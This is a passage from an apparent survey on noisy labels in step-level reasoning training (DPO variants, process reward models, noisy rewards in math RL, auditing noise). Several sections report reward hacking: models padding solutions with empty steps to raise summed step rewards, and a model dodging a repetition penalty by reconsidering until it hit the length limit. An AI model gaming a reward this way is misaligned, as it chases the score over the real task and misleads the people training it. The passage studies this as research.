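The standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so the 3.5-point gain over fine-tuning is reasonably good evidence for the simple method. The steps from weak models did worse even after the digit changes, perhaps because they also differed from the supplied steps in wording. Lahlou and colleagues argue that an arbitrary string of tokens would be useless as a rejected step, but they don't test this.

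Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, used conservative DPO on long chains of reasoning instead of single steps. A tree search supplied the pairs, each with one chain that reached the right answer and one that didn't. Ordinary DPO taught their 8-billion-parameter Llama model to repeat itself and to go on reconsidering until it ran out of room. They added several remedies one after another, with these results on 500 MATH problems:

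| Training, each row added to the one above | Accuracy | Solutions without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.8% | 31.8% |
| Shortest correct chains as preferred examples | 28.0% | 46.4% |
| Conservative DPO | 48.6% | 15.0% |
| Fine-tuning loss added to the DPO loss | 48.6% | 8.6% |
| Ignoring the shared beginning of each pair | 51.0% | 5.8% |

Conservative DPO raised accuracy by 20.6 points, far more than chance could explain. However, the gain isn't good evidence that the loss corrected for wrong labels. Yin and colleagues don't state the flip rate they assumed or measure how many labels were wrong, and their labels came from a rule-based check of final answers. The loss also stops the margin from growing past a fixed point, which alone could prevent training from making the model generate endless text. On a block-stacking puzzle, accuracy with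 conservative DPO fell from 6.8% to 4.4%. On MATH, no version of the preference training beat the fine-tuned model it started from.

### Pairs that a flip cannot repair

All the pair methods in this section assume that one response is better and that the only possible error is swapped labels. This is often reasonable for two complete answers to a general question, but less so for step data, where the labeller usually judges each step separately.

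Suppose a dataset builder judges many steps, half of which are correct, and each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The builder then pairs steps judged correct with steps judged incorrect. About 81% of the pairs are in the right order, 9% contain two correct steps and 9% contain two incorrect steps. Only 1% are swapped, because a swap requires two wrong verdicts in opposite directions. Swaps may be even rarer in practice, since a lenient judge mostly errs by accepting incorrect steps, and rollouts on a hard problem mostly err by rejecting correct ones.

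A builder who knows that 10% of the verdicts are wrong might set ε to 0.1, ten times the true flip rate. Robust DPO would then push the model too hard on every pair. Conservative DPO would stop at a confidence of 0.9, but pairs with two correct steps should have no preference. FA-DPO could learn to ignore these pairs by giving them a flip probability of 0.5, if its features can tell them from other pairs.

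The losses suit pairs from a tree search better, because the search ranks two sibling steps by their estimated values. If the true success rates are 40% and 20% and each step gets eight rollouts, the worse step scores higher about 12% of the time. The preference label is then reversed, if the aim is to prefer the step more likely to succeed. The risk depends on the gap between the success rates, and with rates of 90% and 10% a reversal would almost never happen. A dataset builder could therefore estimate a separate ε for each pair from the rollout counts, instead of guessing it from length or perplexity.

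Text noise is a different problem. These are some pairs for the baker's second step:

| Preferred | Rejected | Effect of swapping the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 36 − 20 = 26 | 36 − 20 = 16 | repairs the pair |
| 36 − 20 = 16 | 16 rolls remain after the sale. | still rejects a correct step |
| Six rolls burned, so 10 are left. | 36 − 20 = 26 | replaces an invention with a wrong sum |
| 36 − ) } = | 36 − 20 = 26 | replaces garbage with a wrong sum |
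| 36 − 20 = 16 | 36 − ) } = | rewards garbage |

In the third and fourth rows, both steps are bad, so training reinforces a bad step whichever one is labeled as preferred. A repair must change the text, for example by resampling until a correct step appears, or drop the pair. In the fourth row, the broken string has a perplexity of 37 and the wrong sum has 2.0, so PerpCorrect would swap the labels with high confidence and record the pair as corrected, even though the new preferred step, 26, is wrong.

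The labels in the last row are already correct, so a method that estimates only label noise leaves those pairs in the data. A parser or a judge that scores each step separately can identify these pairs, as well as pairs in which both steps are bad, which comparing the steps can't reveal.

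## Measuring the noise and what it costs

To choose among these remedies, a dataset builder needs to know how much noise the data contains and how much harm it does. The builder can estimate the amount by reading a sample of steps. To estimate the harm, researchers add known amounts of noise and compare the resulting models.

### Auditing a sample of steps

Suppose an auditor reads 200 randomly chosen steps and finds 20 bad ones. The estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% margin of error of

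$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} = 0.042$$

or about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%.

This calculation assumes the steps are independent. Steps from the same solution tend to be good or bad together, so the auditor should sample steps from many solutions. If the correlation within a solution is 0.3, then 200 steps from 20 solutions carry as much information as 54 independent steps, and the margin grows to 8 points.

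A random sample also provides little information about rare steps. A sample of 200 would include about two of the least likely 1% of steps, with a 13% chance of including none. A selection score that favours surprising steps picks many of its steps from this group, so the auditor should sample it separately. In a dataset of 10,000 steps, the group has only 100, few enough to read in full. If 60 of them are garbled and 9.5% of the remaining steps are bad, the overall rate of bad steps is still only 10%.

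Auditors make mistakes too, so the rate they report needs correcting. If an auditor misses 20% of the bad steps and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, flagging 10% of all steps implies a true rate of (10 − 5) ÷ (100 − 20 − 5), or 6.7%.

The auditor should judge the text first, with the dataset's label hidden, and only then check the label. An invented sample of 200 steps shows why:

| Text of the step | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect |
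|---|---|---|
| Sound | 112 | 12 |
| Ordinary mistake | 6 | 50 |
| Hallucinated, malformed or off-topic | 2 | 18 |

Twenty labels are wrong and 20 steps have bad text, but only two steps have both faults. An audit of the labels alone would therefore miss 18 of the steps with bad text. The Cleanlab estimates given earlier count disagreements between labels and a classifier, so they can't replace reading the steps themselves.

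Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, audited a set of mathematics answers that earlier researchers had treated as entirely wrong. In a random sample of 20, 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognize an equivalent form. They then used GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 to find correct answers in the whole dataset, and removed 16.4% of it. If that were the true share, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. Either the sample was unrepresentative or the search missed some correct answers.

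Zhu and Kang also checked 100 of the language model's decisions by hand and found no errors. They give 3% as the upper limit on the error rate, because at a true rate of 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### Adding noise to general preferences

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much preference noise hurts performance in summarization and dialogue. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct and corrupted them by flipping labels at random, by making flips more likely when the two responses' scores were close, or by adding random errors to the scores. They then trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO and measured how often its responses beat those of the starting model.

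Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. Stronger regularization, through a higher β or more dropout, generally didn't reduce the damage. Filtering the data by confidence helped with some types of noise.

The three types of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters more than the type. But all three types produce random errors, whereas a judge may consistently favour a particular fault, for example by accepting every irrelevant remark. The conclusion may therefore not hold for step labels.

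### Flipping rewards in mathematics

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested the effect of noisy rewards in reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the usual right-or-wrong reward for every sampled solution to a random share of the problems. They chose whole problems because they expected that reversing rewards for individual solutions would mainly slow training.

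The best scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 MATH problems were:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 5% |
| Accurate | 75.85% |
| Reversed for 40% of problems | 72.02% |
| Given for reasoning phrases, without checking the answer | 70.21% |

Training collapsed when the rate reached 50%. Lv and colleagues describe the model as strongly robust, since a loss of 3.8 points is small compared with a gain of about 70. However, most of this gain didn't require accurate rewards. In the last row, the model reached 70.21% when it was rewarded simply for writing phrases such as "First I need to". Accurate rewards added another 5.6 points, and the noise removed 3.8 of them, or about two-thirds. This fraction is rough because each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

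A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model tolerated noise about as well as the larger one, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model tolerated it poorly. On open-ended questions, training with an 85%-accurate reward model gave a net advantage of only 4 points over training with a 75%-accurate one. A 65%-accurate reward model gave clearly worse results.

### Wrong answers that the model already prefers

Zhu and Kang dispute this tolerance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong reference answers that the model itself had generated. When every reference answer was wrong, it scored 9.0 points lower on the 500 MATH problems than when trained on clean data, and no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

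The average loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe, but a loss of 1.5 points on test sets this small could be due to chance.

At intermediate noise levels, the two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Zhu and Kang's models lost a little over 3 points on the MATH problems when half of the reference answers were wrong, close to the 3.8-point loss that Lv and colleagues found at 40% noise. But the kind of noise differed. Reversing the reward on the baker problem would reward every wrong answer, while a wrong reference answer of 6 rewards only that answer.

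Rewarding a model for a mistake it already makes can entrench that mistake. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on clean data, because it could easily reproduce its old errors. Its solutions to AIME competition problems shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training.

Errors made by people also lowered accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from a dataset of database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. A correction method designed for noisy rewards didn't reliably help, even though they gave it the true noise rate in the mathematics experiments. The method assumes that errors are independent of the question, which wasn't the case here.

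All these experiments used rewards for final results. Zhu and Kang leave rewards for individual steps to future work, so the size of the losses may not carry over to step-level training.

### When errors average out

Simple arithmetic explains why random errors can do little harm. Suppose a checker rejects correct solutions at rate $f_n$ and accepts wrong ones at rate $f_p$. A correct solution then earns an average reward of $1 - f_n$ and a wrong one earns $f_p$, so the benefit of being correct is

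$$D = 1 - f_n - f_p$$

When 40% of rewards are reversed, $D$ is 0.2, so training still favours correct solutions, but the signal is weaker. At 50%, $D$ is zero and the reward contains no information, which fits the collapse that Lv and colleagues observed. Above 50%, training favours wrong solutions.

Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), analyse when noise slows learning and when it reverses it. They predict that noise mainly affects the speed of learning as long as the reward remains informative, and the experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) are consistent with this prediction.

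An average error rate can hide a systematic error, though. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of steps at random. It accepts one subtraction slip in ten, but correct subtractions still score far higher on average. Now suppose instead that 10% of all steps are off-topic remarks, and the judge's only error is to accept all of them. Its overall error rate is the same, but an off-topic remark scores as high as a correct step. $D$ is therefore zero for these remarks, and more data from the same judge won't change that.

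Methods that estimate how often one label turns into another are also poorly suited to this setting. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that wrong answers in reasoning tasks don't belong to a fixed set of classes. For example, a wrong reference answer to the baker problem could be almost any number.

### Reward models that accept wrong steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, measured how often PRMs accept wrong steps. On PRMBench, a test with step labels, the 7-billion-parameter PRM released by the Qwen team accepted 69.3% of wrong steps but rejected only 4.3% of correct ones. The researchers attribute this partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, even though most of the solutions are wrong.

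They argue that accepting wrong steps is worse than rejecting correct ones, and support this with a simplified model of best-of-N selection, in which a reward model chooses among N sampled solutions. Let $p$ be the share of sampled solutions that are correct, $\alpha$ the share of wrong solutions that the reward model accepts and $\beta$ the share of correct ones that it rejects. With many samples, the chance that an accepted solution is correct is

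$$P = \frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

When half of the solutions are correct, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0$, the result is 83%, and more samples can't raise it. If $\alpha$ is 0, the result is 100% for any $\beta$ below 1. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives only increase the number of samples needed.

That conclusion holds only when there are no false positives. With $\alpha$ at 0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the result falls from 83% to 71%, so false negatives also lower the ceiling. Real PRMs give graded scores instead of accepting or rejecting solutions, so the formula is only a rough guide.

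Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of steps to score the correct step above the wrong one. They made about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K and created many more by using a later step of a solution as the rejected next step. For example, after the baker's first step, "16 ÷ 4 = 4" is true but comes too early. Creating pairs this way can add label noise, because some calculations can be done in either order.

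PRISM also drops pairs in which the current PRM scores the rejected step higher. This may remove wrong labels, but it also removes the clearest examples of the fault that PRISM is meant to correct. The PRMBench results were:

| PRM | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Extra pairs, ordinary loss | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
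| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Agrawal and colleagues report a better balance between the two errors at other cutoffs too, so PRISM did more than make the PRM stricter on this test. Results on ProcessBench were less favourable. On its MATH problems, the PRM located 72.6% of errors, up from 67.0%, but accepted 82.0% of correct solutions, down from 91.1%. Average F1 over the benchmark's four parts fell from 73.0 to 72.3.

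They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each PRM as the reward. Its GSM8K accuracy was 42.5% with PRISM and 31.2% with the original PRM, but the difference on 500 MATH problems was only 1.6 points. They did no run without a PRM, so we can't tell whether either PRM was better than rewarding final answers alone.

### Finding errors and choosing answers

A PRM's ability to find errors doesn't translate directly into better answers. Xie and colleagues also used their three 7-billion-parameter PRMs to choose among eight solutions. The last two columns give average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, for solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one:

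| Method | ProcessBench F1 | 3 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | – | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| PRM, raw Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 60.4% | 71.5% |
| PRM, filtered labels | 44.3 | 63.2% | 74.7% |
| PRM, filtered and relabelled | 57.4 | 65.4% | 75.9% |
| Majority vote | – | 66.3% | 75.8% |

For the larger model, sampling eight solutions and choosing one with the PRM trained on raw labels was worse than generating a single greedy answer. Sampled solutions are often less accurate than greedy ones, so this doesn't prove that the PRM chose worse than chance. Reporting the average accuracy of the eight solutions would show whether it did.

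Cleaner labels raised F1 by 27 points but raised the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 4.4 points. Even the best PRM did no better than a majority vote, which doesn't use a PRM.

In the Qwen team's comparison, described earlier, the PRM that was worst at finding errors was the best at choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues found that several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In best-of-eight selection, the lowest step score largely determines a solution's rank, so these PRMs' rankings often depended more on the answer than on the reasoning.

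The rule for combining step scores also matters. Using the last step's score worked better than using the product or minimum of all the scores for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Comparing PRMs under a single rule can therefore favour one type of label.

### Learning to exploit step rewards

If a reinforcement learning trainer adds up the PRM's step scores, the model can raise its reward by writing more steps. A complete solution with three sound steps scored 0.9 each gets 2.7, and adding five empty remarks scored 0.8 each would raise this to 6.7. Taking the average or the minimum removes this incentive, but a single vague sentence scored 0.95 would then beat the complete solution.

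Lv and colleagues observed a similar problem when they rewarded reasoning phrases. They penalized repetition so that the model wouldn't keep writing "We know that". The model instead kept reconsidering the problem from different viewpoints, which avoided the penalty. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as solutions reached the length limit without a final answer. In one example, the model continued reasoning after it had found the right answer.

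This reward counted phrases and didn't use a PRM, so the sentence-level reward described earlier, which led small models to write correct but uninformative sentences, is a closer parallel. Both cases suggest that trainers should read samples of the model's output during training, since the reward can keep rising while the solutions get worse.

### Process rewards that did not help

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, tried many kinds of process reward and found none effective. They trained three Qwen models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on two sets of artificial problems. In one set, the model had to work out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons, and in the other, it had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. About half the problems had a missing or altered link, so the model had to recognize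 that the conclusion didn't follow.

They split the reasoning at sentences, line breaks or explicit step markers. They scored the steps with a language-model judge, rules that checked intermediate values, or entropy-based measures. They also tried different ways of combining the step rewards with the final-answer reward. None of these attempts gave a useful learning signal, and any reward that seemed plausible was specific to one task.

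Label noise probably doesn't explain all of these failures. The program that generated the price problems had access to every intermediate value, so rules that checked those values should have made few errors. However, Liu and colleagues give no scores for the failed attempts, and results might differ with larger models or ordinary mathematics problems.

Adding a correct solution to each group of sampled ones did work. The 1.7-billion-parameter model then scored 99.3%, compared with 50% under ordinary GRPO, where it answered "Unknown" to every price problem. When every sampled solution fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce unless a correct one is added.

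A later method, *Cliff* (2026), uses a teacher model to judge reasoning during training. The teacher agreed with an automatic answer checker on 85% to 90% of responses. In some of the disagreements, the checker accepted the answer but the teacher rejected the reasoning. A process reward could add information in these cases, but a weaker teacher agreed with the checker less often, so some of the disagreements are probably the teacher's mistakes.

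### Testing a remedy on its own

To isolate the effect of a remedy, researchers should train the same starting model with and without it, using the same number of steps, tokens and updates. If a filter removes 500 steps, researchers should replace those with the next 500 on the list. Otherwise, the comparison also measures the effect of having less data. Another run that replaces 500 random steps instead would show whether any change to the selection has a similar effect.

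The first two PRMs of Xie and colleagues come close to this design because they use the same solutions and differ only in whether the labels were filtered. The ISLA experiments are further from it because they lack a run without clipping.

The researchers should also read a sample of the steps that the remedy removed or capped. If 150 of 200 are garbled, the remedy is probably working as intended. If only 20 are garbled, an improvement may come from something else, such as a change in average step length. In a separate run, the researchers could add a known number of garbled steps to measure how much harm they do and how many the remedy catches.

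Small improvements need a careful comparison. On 5,000 test problems with accuracy near 55%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1 point. If both models answer the same problems and exactly one is right on 10% of them, the standard error falls to about 0.45 points. This figure leaves out variation between training runs, so repeating training with different random seeds is still necessary.

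A model's reasoning steps can also change without affecting its final-answer accuracy. An auditor should therefore count the hallucinated, malformed and off-topic steps in a sample from each model, without knowing which model wrote which solution. With 1,000 steps per model, each from a different solution, a fall from 4% to 2% would be about 2.6 standard errors. With 200 steps per model, the same fall would be only about 1.2 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance.
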